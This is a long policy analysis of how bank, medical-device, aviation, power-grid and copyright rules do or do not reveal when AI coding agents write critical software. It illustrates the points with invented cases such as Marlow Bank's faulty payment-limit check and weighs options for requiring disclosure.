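Marlow Bank, an invented bank in Dublin, runs a payment system it built itself. One of its engineers asks a coding agent to rewrite the function that checks whether a payment would take a customer over the daily limit. The bank releases the new version, which fails a week later.

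| Step | What Marlow has to do | Could the supervisor learn that an agent wrote the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Document the purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome | Only if Marlow chooses to mention it |
| Writing | Make users identifiable for what they do in its systems | Yes, if the agent has its own account |
| Testing | Review the source code and deal with any weaknesses | Only if the reviewer notes it |
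| Approval | Keep the approvers independent of those who requested and made the change | Only if the approver notes it |
| Release | Log the change and prepare a way to undo it | Yes, if the log names the agent |
| Listing suppliers | Enter the coding tool's supplier in a register | No, only that Marlow buys from the supplier |
| Reporting the failure | Explain the root cause | Only if Marlow mentions it in its own words |

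The testing rules are the same whoever wrote the code. Marlow has to review the source code with static tests, which examine the code without running it, and dynamic tests, which run it. More critical systems need more testing, so the limit check should get a lot.

If Marlow had bought the payment system from a supplier, it would have to analyse the source code only "where feasible", and many suppliers keep their code secret. Marlow would then know little about who wrote the limit check, and its supervisor would probably know even less.

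The rule on approval calls for independence between the "functions" that approve changes and those that request and implement them, but it does not require a person to do the approving. Marlow might have one team's agent write the limit check and another team's agent approve it. The two teams would be formally independent, but if both agents ran on the same model, the reviewer might well miss the author's mistakes.

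A supervisor is most likely to find out who wrote the code from the bank's logs. The Commission requires banks to log events related to changes, protect the logs from tampering and limit shared accounts. Each member of staff must have a unique account, and banks must be able to identify "natural persons and systems" that access their information. But if Marlow's agent works through the engineer's account, as Amazon's Kiro may have done, the log will show the engineer's name.

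A supervisor could fix much of this by telling banks to give every coding agent its own account. There is also a security reason to do this, because APRA has found that firms' access systems haven't adjusted to AI agents. Marlow's logs would then show which changes came from agents, but they would still miss suggestions that an engineer accepted from autocomplete or pasted in from a chatbot. The supervisor would also have to ask for the logs before the bank deletes them, because each bank decides how long to keep them.

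### What the supplier register shows

Under DORA, financial firms also keep a register of their technology suppliers in a standard format. The European Union gives 19 codes for types of service, none of them for AI. Marlow might enter its coding agent as software development, a software licence or software delivered over the internet. A supervisor looking for banks that use a particular agent would have to search by the supplier's name. If the supplier also sold Marlow email and storage, the annual spending figure would cover all three.

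The company that sells a coding tool may not make the model inside it, and the model's maker can be missing from the register. Marlow has to list a supplier's subcontractors mainly when the service supports a critical or important function, and then only those whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. Customers could still make payments if the coding agent stopped working, so Marlow could reasonably argue that the agent doesn't support a critical function and leave out the model's maker.

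The register is useful for identifying what would stop if a supplier went out of business. It is poorly matched to the risk from AI-written code, because that code and its faults remain in use after the tool that wrote it is gone.

### The EU incident form

When the limit check fails, Marlow has to decide whether the incident is major, which depends on things like the number of customers affected and how long the service is down. If it is, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of noticing the problem. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report with the root cause within a month after that.

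The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains the form for all three reports. The form has 76 fields, and none of them is about AI.

The final report comes closest to covering AI-written code. Marlow has to choose root causes from a list, and several might fit the same failure. It could choose a failure of software testing, because the tests missed the fault, a failure of change management, because somebody approved it too quickly, or "human error: mistake", if it blamed the engineer who instructed the agent. All of these could be accurate, but the supervisor would not learn from any of them that an agent wrote the code.

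Marlow must then describe in its own words "all underlying reasons and primary factors" that contributed. If it considers the agent's mistake a primary factor, it should say so. But a bank that thinks the real failure was in testing could honestly leave the agent out. Even if every bank mentioned AI when it mattered, supervisors would have to find the mentions in thousands of free-text answers, in many languages. Answers to a yes/no question would be much easier to count.

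### The causes of major incidents in 2025

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers the first year of these reports. The three authorities, which coordinate supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets across the EU, counted 3,383 major incidents, more than 60% of them at banks. Firms could choose more than one root cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

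| Root cause | Share of major incidents |
| --- | --- |
| System failure or malfunction | 50% |
| External event | 32% |
| Process failure | 19% |
| Human error | 12% |

These figures don't show how many incidents involved AI-written code. "System failure" includes worn-out hardware and badly configured networks as well as faulty programs. A rare fault in a storage device caused one of the year's largest events, an outage of about ten hours in February 2025 at TARGET2, a system that settles payments between banks.

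The authorities traced 29% of major incidents to third parties, including technology suppliers and other financial firms. Many small banks belong to the same group and share infrastructure, so one failure can produce dozens of incident reports. A faulty AI-written change at a shared supplier would reach all those banks at once, even if none of them used AI to write code.

The first year's data also suggest that firms would struggle with harder questions. Some firms entered a date when asked how much money they had recovered after an incident, and about 15% left the costs field blank. One firm applied the definition of a major incident differently for so long that it inflated the count for its whole sector. The authorities expect better data from 2026, when a new reporting tool will introduce automatic checks, which can reject errors such as a date in a field for euros. But such checks can't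 detect that a firm has reported that AI wrote 40% of its code when the true share was 70%.

### The British rules from March 2027

*PS26/2* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), creates a single regime, starting on 18 March 2027, for reporting operational incidents and important suppliers. The FCA wrote the rules with the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority.

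Linklaters explains that an operational incident disrupts a service to somebody outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of their data. A firm must report an incident only if it meets one of the regulators' thresholds, such as a risk of intolerable harm to consumers. The report is due within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident qualifies, or within four hours for payment companies. Banks must also send updates and a final report, which is normally due within 30 working days of solving the problem.

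Firms don't need to report near misses. If Marlow operated in London and caught the agent's mistake an hour before release, the regulators would not hear about it. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but near misses are the least damaging way to learn that a coding agent keeps making the same mistake.

The British form probably has no question about AI. A-Team Insight gives incident type, affected services, root cause, impact and the progress of repairs as examples of the form's core fields. A question about AI could appear elsewhere, but neither Linklaters nor Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* mentions one. As in the EU, a bank could bring up AI-written code when it explains the root cause.

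A new question about AI-written code would also go against the direction of the reform. After consulting the industry, the regulators merged three proposed incident reports into one, removed some fields and made others optional, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). About 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will file a simpler "standard" report (*FCA Policy Statement on operational incident and third party reporting*). Banks and payment companies face a more demanding "enhanced" version. Shah describes how the rules affect payment companies in *New operational incident reporting rules for payment service providers*. If AI-written code turns out to cause many outages, the FCA could add a question when it reviews the rules two years after they take effect.

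The British rules on suppliers may cover coding tools better than DORA's register does. Firms must notify the regulators of "material" arrangements and list them all once a year. An arrangement is material if a disruption *or a failure in the performance* of the product could cause intolerable harm to customers, threaten the financial system or cast serious doubt on whether the firm meets its regulatory obligations. A coding agent that writes a faulty limit check has arguably failed in its performance, even though it never stopped working. Marlow could reply that its own testing should have caught the fault, so the agent is not material.

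According to Forvis Mazars, the FCA's examples of material arrangements include AI models used for trading, while its examples of non-material ones include website monitoring tools. A coding agent is somewhere between the two, so the examples don't settle whether it is material. Even if Marlow listed its agent, the regulators would learn the supplier's name, the type of service and how easily the bank could replace it, but not which code the agent had written.

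### Questions from American examiners

American banks have long had guidance on model risk, the danger that a faulty mathematical model will lead a bank to a bad decision, for example about whom to lend to. The three federal banking regulators updated it on 17 April 2026. The updated guidance excludes generative AI and agents, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators said they would not criticise a bank for departing from it. They plan to ask banks separately how they use AI, including generative AI and agents.

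Leaving generative AI out of model risk guidance probably makes little difference to AI-written code, because the guidance covers models that a bank runs. Marlow's limit check is an ordinary program that contains no model, even though the agent wrote it.

Examiners are asking about AI in person and in writing. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story from June 2026, cites three unnamed sources who say the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency are asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The regulators also want to know who supervises the AI, whether the bank can switch it off, and what happens if a supplier has a security breach. One source said that AI now comes up in every examination. The examiners are gathering information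 for now and haven't told banks what to do.

The questions became more pointed in the autumn. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use technology developed in China and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. None of the reported questions is about who wrote a bank's software, but examinations are private, so an examiner may have asked about it without the press hearing.

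Unlike a form, this informal approach lets examiners follow up immediately. An examiner who hears that agents write most of a bank's payments code can ask who reviews it and request three recent examples. But different examiners will ask different questions, so the banks' answers can't be combined to describe the whole industry.

### The European Central Bank's letter on cyberattacks

The most recent demand for information in Europe concerns attacks that use AI. In July, the head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). New models can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks very quickly, so Buch asked each bank to submit a plan by 31 October for strengthening its defences. The plans were to cover faster repairs, better monitoring and checks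 on suppliers.

Buch recommends that banks properly consider secure code alongside delivery deadlines, but does not ask them who or what writes their code. That seems reasonable for security purposes, because an attacker with a powerful model can exploit a flaw in a program from 1998 as easily as one that an AI agent introduced last week. The ECB also expects banks to repair software more often and in larger volumes, which will put more pressure on the change controls that APRA found under strain.

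The letter contains one piece of evidence that disclosure takes time away from other work. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the urgent work. It therefore reduced its routine requests for information at a time when it considered banks' software to be in serious danger. A question about AI-written code would fit into that questionnaire, but answering it would have to be more useful than whatever else the bank's engineers could do with the time.

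### Many banks, one model's mistakes

The best argument for confidential disclosure is that, if many banks depend on the same few models, only a supervisor could spot a mistake they have in common.

For example, suppose a customer has a daily limit of €1,000, and two payments of €800 arrive at the same instant. For each payment, the limit check looks up what the customer has already spent that day, finds nothing, and lets the payment through. A test that sends one payment at a time would miss this fault. If one version of a popular model often writes limit checks this way, a gang of thieves that notices could exploit the same fault at more than one bank.

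Faults that hit many banks at once are worse than the same number spread over time. Suppose each of forty banks has a 1% chance in a given year of a software fault that stops its payments. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is less than one in 100 billion. If all forty banks rely on the same model and it is the only source of the fault, there is a 1% chance that they all have it at once. Both cases average 0.4 faulty banks a year, but a country can cope with one bank stopping payments far more easily than with forty. Real banks would fall somewhere between these extremes.

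Now suppose researchers discover the fault in Model X, and a supervisor wants to know which of four banks are exposed.

| Bank | AI share | Coding tool | Who wrote the limit check | Exposed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | Tool 1 | Model X | Yes |
| B | 25% | Tool 2 | Model X | Yes |
| C | 90% | Tool 1 | Model Y | No |
| D | 60% | Tool 2 | A person | No |

The AI shares would mislead the supervisor, since they make Banks A and C look identical and Bank B look the safest of the four. The tool's name doesn't help either, because one tool can run different models. APRA similarly warns that AI built into developer tools can hide the underlying model from the firm using it. The supervisor needs a label on each component giving the model and its version, because the next version may not make the same mistake.

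The supervisor might not need the labels even if they were perfect. It could send all four banks a description of the fault and tell them to test for it. For a fault in one well-known function, the test might take an afternoon, and it would also catch the same mistake in code a person wrote. Labels are more valuable when the fault could be in thousands of places and a bank has to decide where to look first, but then the bank needs them more than the supervisor does. This is a reason to require banks to keep records of which model wrote which code and produce them on request, rather than submit them every year.

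It is also unclear how often banks using the same model would end up with the same faults in their code, and no published figure seems to measure this. Banks use different programming languages, build on different old systems and give their agents different instructions. The tests by Wu and colleagues showed that instructions alone can change how secure a model's code is, so two banks with the same model could end up with code of quite different quality.

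Those tests also suggest that different models often fail at the same things. All six failed on more than half of the tasks, though perhaps in different ways. If all the leading models share many weaknesses, a supervisor who knows which model each bank uses still can't tell which banks are safe.

A supervisor might want to know about concentration in advance, so that it can plan for a fault. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace it. A list of the tools and models each bank uses would be enough for this purpose. Supervisors could get some of that information from the AI companies, which know who their customers are. APRA already plans to talk to AI suppliers as part of its supervision of AI, and the British regulators intend to use their new registers to identify suppliers important enough to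 regulate directly.

Supervisors could also look for shared faults in incident reports. If the EU form included a field for the model and version that wrote the failed code, the same answer from six banks in a month would be worth investigating. An investigation would come too late for those six banks but might help others avoid a similar failure.

An AI share might help supervisors judge whether one model's changes fail unusually often. Suppose they trace 200 failures to AI-written changes, and Model X wrote 120 of them. If Model X writes 60% of the AI-written changes at those banks, they should expect 120 failures. If it writes only 30%, its changes are failing at twice the expected rate. Supervisors would need to know how much each model writes across the industry, though they could probably estimate this from a sample of banks.

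## Medical devices, aircraft and power grids

Bank supervisors mostly examine software already in use, but medical device and aircraft regulators can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with it. Even they don't appear to ask what share of its code AI wrote. Aviation regulators come closest to asking something more useful, since an aircraft maker has to tell the certifier when a software tool takes over a required check and nobody verifies the tool's output.

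### What the FDA sees of a device's software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, lists the software documents a manufacturer should submit. The manufacturer should provide the longer "Enhanced" set if a software failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, and the "Basic" set otherwise. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must satisfy the law in some other way.

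An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, would need Enhanced documentation because an overdose can kill. If a coding agent rewrote the function that sets the pump's flow rate, the manufacturer would send the FDA the software's requirements, its detailed design, a risk analysis, test results for individual pieces of code, and a brief description of the changes in each tested version. The manufacturer wouldn't have to send the code itself, as the FDA noted in its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance. These documents could look the same whether an engineer or an agent wrote the function.

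The FDA comes closest to asking about AI when it recommends a summary of how the manufacturer develops software, including the "methods, and tools" it uses. A coding agent is a tool, so a careful manufacturer would name it. But a manufacturer can instead declare that it follows parts of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, and that declaration wouldn't name any tools.

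Evidence that AI-written code has more flaws would probably not change what the FDA asks for. Manufacturers choose the documentation level based on the harm a failure could do before counting any safeguards. The FDA also considers the probability of a software failure so hard to estimate that manufacturers should sometimes assume it will happen. The pump would need Enhanced documentation even if its programmers rarely made mistakes.

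The FDA's expectations about timing could cause more trouble for companies that use agents. The agency expects the design to guide the programming, and warns that records written long afterwards may raise concerns about whether the developer controls the process. A developer can now describe a pump to an agent, get working software the same day and have the agent write the specification afterwards. An inspector could discover this by comparing the documents' dates with the commit history, without knowing who wrote any particular line.

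The FDA does not appear to ask specifically about AI-written code in any current guidance. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers AI tools that manufacturers use in production or quality management, but not the testing of the device's own software. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is about devices that contain generative AI. The FDA came a little closer in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, where it recommended early contact when a company uses "new and emerging technology" to develop or design a device, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in medical regulation. Such technology could include a coding agent, but the recommendation is only advice.

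Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a voluntary file in which an AI company would confidentially give the FDA details of a model, including how it fails in healthcare. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing it. The FDA has in mind models that run inside devices, but the idea could be adapted to coding tools. An AI company could describe its coding model's typical mistakes once, instead of leaving every device maker to discover them. The FDA recognises that AI companies have limited incentive to take part.

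Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, sees no legal obstacle to AI-written code. In *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), it argues that no code is "inherently compliant", whoever wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence about the code. It points out that the industry once expected the FDA to reject software developed in short, repeated cycles, and the FDA has since cleared many such products. Innolitics admits that many consultants disagree, and it has a commercial interest in getting such devices cleared. Still, its reading fits the FDA's guidance, in which the agency recommends no particular development method.

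The argument is weaker on safety. An agent can write plausible evidence as easily as it writes code. Kemper warned of this for compliance documents in general. Innolitics itself insists that the evidence must accurately describe the code, and it calls code that no person has read "dark code". None of the documents on the FDA's list would show how much dark code a pump contains.

### SBOMs and the medical software standard

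The FDA also requires an SBOM for any "cyber device" under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, in the U.S. Code, defines this as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The SBOM must include commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The FDA recommends that manufacturers also list the components they developed themselves, and state whether each component is still maintained and when support ends. An internet-connected pump's SBOM would therefore list the component that sets the flow rate, but not whether an agent wrote it.

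IEC 62304 requires more detail about tools, though most of it goes in the manufacturer's own files. It divides software into Class A, which cannot cause injury, Class B, which can cause a minor injury, and Class C, which can cause death or serious injury. For Class C, the development plan must cover the standards, methods and tools used to write the software. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also consider which defects its programming technology tends to introduce. The pump maker would probably have to include the coding agent in its plan and look for the agent's typical mistakes.

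A manufacturer's declaration to the FDA at the Enhanced level covers all the planning clauses, including the one on planning tools, but the FDA's list of clauses for the Basic level leaves that one out.

The standard also has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, which covers ready-made components and older software without adequate development records. AI-written code wouldn't automatically be included. If the pump maker wrote the requirements first and recorded how it reviewed and tested the agent's work, the function wouldn't be SOUP, but an undocumented prototype from the same agent might be. A disclosure mandate could copy this distinction by asking firms to identify critical code whose development they can't document, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

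It may already be too late to add a question about AI tools to the second edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. Critical Software, an engineering company, reports that the new edition reached its final draft stage in May 2026 and should appear in 2027, with regulators taking another two to three years to adopt it formally. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the main changes include replacing the three safety classes with two levels and extending the standard to more healthcare software. The first edition dates from 2006, so if the question is left out now, the next chance to add it could be many years away.

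### How aviation treats software tools

Aircraft makers in the United States and Europe normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that Europe calls ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a way to meet the law. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* describes the standard as a set of objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that the company has met them. The number of objectives depends on the harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26.

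Early in a project, the company sends the certifier a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. The plan describes how the company will meet the objectives, and normally lists the important tools and which of them the company will qualify. Qualifying a tool means producing formal evidence that it can be trusted with a particular job, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out how.

A company must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires, *and* nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. A mistake in a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a machine can run, could crash an aircraft. But companies generally don't qualify their compilers, because they test the program the compiler produces.

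### A language model writes a flight-control function

Suppose an aircraft maker asks a language model to write a function that limits how far the elevators can move at high speed. The elevators are the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, and moving them too far could break the aircraft, so this is Level A software. The maker can either verify the function as if an engineer had written it or rely on the model and qualify it as a tool.

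To verify the function, the company would start with written requirements. Someone other than the code's author would check that the code meets them and that every part of it traces back to a requirement. The second check is particularly useful with language models, which sometimes add features nobody asked for. The company would then test the function against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests ran.

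For Level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose the limit should apply when the aircraft is fast and either its flaps are up or a backup mode is on. There are eight combinations of these three conditions, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Fast? | Flaps up? | Backup mode on? | Should the limit apply? |
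| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, tests 1 and 3 only in the flaps, and tests 3 and 4 only in the backup mode. If the model had mistakenly written the function to require all three conditions, the function would fail test 1, as it would if a person had made the same mistake.

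If the company does all this, it doesn't need to qualify the model, and the certifier has little reason to care who wrote the function. But the company saves time only on writing the code, which is a small part of the work at Level A. If the model also drafted the requirements, people would have to review those thoroughly too, since a wrong speed in a requirement would end up in both the code and the tests, and every test would pass.

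The company might therefore want to let a model do some of the checking. What it would have to qualify depends on the job it gives the model:

| What the model does for Level A software | Who verifies the result? | Qualification needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the function | The company, with every required check | None |
| Writes the function | Nobody, for at least one required check | Level 1, the strictest |
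| Carries out a required review of the code | Nobody | Level 5, the lightest |
| Carries out a review that also justifies skipping other checks | Nobody | Level 4 |

A model that writes code needs stricter qualification than one that only reviews it, because writing code can introduce errors into the aircraft, whereas a review can only miss them. Level 5 qualification doesn't require records of how the tool's maker built it, which an AI company might refuse to provide, but the aircraft maker would still have to define exactly what the model must detect and show that it does so. That might be feasible for a narrow rule, such as a ban on a certain type of instruction, but would be much harder for a general requirement to find any mistake.

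Level 1 is hard for any tool to achieve, but some have. SCADE's code generator, for example, converts a precise diagram of a control system into code by fixed rules. Its maker can state what the generator should do with each symbol, trace that requirement to the generator's own code and test it. A language model has no line of code that handles elevator limits correctly. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, so testing every line of the program that runs the model would reveal almost nothing about what the model will write.

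*Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises similar difficulties. Qualification depends on predictable behaviour, but a model's output is probabilistic. Companies may not know how a model was trained, and may be unable to estimate its error rate or get an explanation of its decisions. The slides conclude that a human must stay in the loop until somebody updates the qualification standard.

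A company could make a model more repeatable by freezing its version and turning off the randomness in its answers. The same prompt should then give the same code, but a slightly different prompt could still lead to a different mistake. Testing would not easily make up for this unpredictability. The company would need about 30,000 test functions with no mistakes, each verified by other means, to be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than one function in 10,000 wrong. The result would apply only to that version and to similar tasks, so the company would have to repeat much of the work when it changed models.

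### What aviation authorities said in 2025 and 2026

Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appears to have issued a specific rule on AI-written flight software, but EASA has applied the existing principle to AI. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. A company that relies on the output in safety-related work without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

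The FAA has published less on this question. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) sets policy for the agency's own staff and contractors, not for companies seeking approval of an aircraft. In an earlier roadmap on AI safety, the FAA advises working within existing safety requirements and treating AI "as a tool, not a human". If certifiers apply that advice to coding, a model can't replace the independent reviewer unless the company qualifies the model. EU banks have more freedom, since DORA doesn't prevent one team's agent from approving another team's work.

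New standards may eventually make qualification easier. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also give the end of 2026 as the planned date for a joint European and American aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, but that standard mainly covers AI that runs inside aviation systems.

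US law also requires makers of large aircraft to disclose how safety-critical functions work and how they can fail, regardless of how the software was written. Congress created this duty in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* implements it. In both crashes, an automatic function had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing later admitted that employees had misled the FAA about it. The FAA needed to know how that function worked and could fail, and a figure for how much of the code AI wrote would not have helped.

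### Power companies and their suppliers

Electricity regulators set rules for how power companies buy and install software, but they don't approve each piece before a company uses it. In North America, the main rules come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory for the companies that run the high-voltage grid.

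CIP-013 requires these companies to have a plan for cybersecurity risks from suppliers of their more important control systems. For software purchases, the plan must cover how suppliers will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, and how the company will verify that software and updates are genuine. CIP-013 doesn't require companies to ask how the supplier wrote the code or to renegotiate existing contracts.

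CIP-010 requires a company to keep a record of the software on each important system, including any custom software, and to authorise and document changes to that software. Before installing a supplier's update, the company must verify who it came from and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. For the most important systems, it must also test changes before making them. If one of the company's engineers had an AI agent write a small program for a control room, the company would have to list the program as custom software but would not have to say that an agent wrote it.

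Checking a digital signature shows where software came from but not how the supplier made it. In 2020, attackers slipped malicious code into updates of Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, so customers who checked it found nothing wrong. An update that an AI agent wrote and nobody read would also pass this check.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to apply from October 2024, covers energy companies, hospitals, water suppliers and many others. It requires them to manage risks from suppliers. When they choose their security measures, they must consider the quality of their direct suppliers' products and cybersecurity practices, "including their secure development procedures". A power company could reasonably ask whether a supplier uses coding agents and who reviews the agents' work, though NIS2 doesn't specifically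 require it to ask either question.

NIS2 also lets EU authorities jointly assess risks in critical technology supply chains. They could use these assessments to study dependence on a few coding models. After a significant incident, a company has a month to send a final report that includes the likely root cause. As with the other European incident reports, mentioning AI-written code is optional.

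### What triggers disclosure

| Rules | What triggers the duty | What somebody might learn about AI-written code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA guidance | The harm a software failure could cause | Which coding agent the manufacturer used, if it summarises its tools |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | A tool replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output | Which checks the company has left to a model |
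| CIP-013 and CIP-010 | A company buys software or changes an important system | Usually nothing, only whether the software is genuine |
| NIS2 | A company in a covered sector relies on a supplier or has a serious incident | How the supplier develops software, if the company asks |

A disclosure rule based on harm is good for deciding which software deserves attention, but not what to ask about AI. A rule based on suppliers misses all the software a company writes itself, and a supplier may know as little as its customer about what an AI agent did.

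Aviation's trigger is the most promising for a disclosure mandate because it would remain useful even if AI wrote all the code. Two companies whose code was all written by AI might still differ greatly in how many checks they leave to AI. The trigger would also require far less paperwork than labelling every line, since a company that verified everything would have nothing to report.

Aviation has a detailed list of required checks, but most industries don't. If a company has never required anyone to approve changes, an agent that makes an unapproved change hasn't replaced a check. Amazon's Kiro incident was arguably like this. A rule that copied only aviation's trigger would require the least from companies with the weakest controls, so regulators would first have to set a minimum list of checks. Because of DORA, banking is closer to having such a list than most industries, at least in the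 EU.

### The objection that pre-approval is too slow

Most software companies could not work under the FDA's or the FAA's procedures. For its most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide most cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. At the rate He and colleagues measured in April 2026, an average developer at the company they studied would open about 130 pull requests in that time. Aircraft certification takes far longer. In December 2025, the chair of a congressional subcommittee said that "no one" yet had a certified electric vertical-takeoff aircraft (Holland & Knight, 2026). Software is only one reason for that delay, but few banks would accept a similar wait for a new payments app.

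Delay can also make software less safe. If a bank or power company had to wait three months for permission to fix a security hole, attackers would have those three months to exploit it. The European Central Bank is asking banks to fix their software faster for this reason.

The FDA has looked for ways to reduce the wait. Since December 2022, it has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about devices containing generative AI before they go on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, partly because studies before approval can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. But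 if a device can kill, monitoring may detect a fault only after it has hurt somebody.

The objection is convincing against requiring approval for most software, but much less so against requiring disclosure. A bank could record each time an AI tool did a required check that no person repeated, and still release the change immediately. Its supervisor could read the record at the next inspection, choose a few of those changes and have someone check them by hand.

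## Rules that already require AI-written code to be declared

Some people already have to declare AI-written code. The US Copyright Office requires it of anyone who registers a program, and about half of the open-source projects with an AI policy require it of contributors. The EU and California have laws on labelling AI-generated content, but they don't cover source code. None of these rules is meant to keep critical software safe, but they give some idea of how many people comply with such a duty and whether anyone uses the declarations.

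### Copyright registration

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office therefore needs to know which parts of a work a person created, and its 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than minimal. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes the procedure, under which applicants claim the parts that people wrote and can also claim the arrangement of human and AI material if it is creative.

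Suppose Calder Payments, the invented firm whose payment-router component has 3,600 AI-written lines, registers that component. Calder would claim the code its employees wrote and exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence". That phrase is more or less the whole declaration. Calder doesn't have to give the number of lines, the functions they belong to or the model that wrote them.

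The Copyright Office also uses a different test from the definition of AI-written code used so far, under which a line stays AI-written after a person edits it. Copyright depends on who had creative control. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, an unofficial draft, distinguishes three cases. Nobody holds copyright in code that an AI wrote without human creative input. If a person wrote much of the program and an AI wrote some portions, copyright protects only the person's work. If the person used AI as a tool and kept creative control, copyright protects the whole program. Apache puts most of its contributors in this last group, including those who have an AI draft the code and then review and integrate it. That looks optimistic, because the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author,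 and checking the AI's code for mistakes doesn't obviously add anything creative.

The Copyright Office can do little to check a declaration. Its examiners generally accept what applicants tell them unless something in the application contradicts it. For a program, they normally see only the first and last 25 pages of source code, and a firm can black out its trade secrets. At 50 lines a page, that would be 2,500 of payment-router's 12,000 lines, and examiners couldn't tell from reading them which ones an AI wrote.

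A serious check is likely only if Calder goes to court. A firm normally has to register an American work before it can sue anyone for copying it, and a court can disregard the registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. If Calder sued a rival, the rival's lawyers would have good reason to find out how much of payment-router's code AI wrote. They could ask for the commit history and quote any high AI share that Calder had claimed to investors. But few programs get that far. Registration is voluntary, and a company that keeps its source code secret can often rely on trade secret law instead.

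### Content-labelling laws in the EU and California

The European Commission excludes source code from the EU's marking duty, Article 50(2) of the AI Act. Its July 2026 guidelines also exclude database queries, configuration files and "infrastructure-as-code", which would include a template like the one in Amazon's Kiro incident. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's set of answers to common questions, lists "source code" among the outputs outside the duty, without qualification. The guidelines only interpret the law, so the EU's Court of Justice could one day disagree with them.

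The exclusion probably doesn't extend to documents about the code, a point the Irish law firm William Fry made about the draft guidelines. If a coding agent wrote a payment system and its user manual, the agent's maker might have to mark the manual but not the payment system.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives some idea of what the duty would have meant for software. According to the law firm WSGR, AI companies that sign it will usually need at least two kinds of marking, such as information attached to the file and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry attached information, and passages under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) don't need a watermark. Many bug fixes are shorter than that. Signatories can also log what their systems generate, which might suit software better because a programmer who edits the code later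 can't alter the AI company's log.

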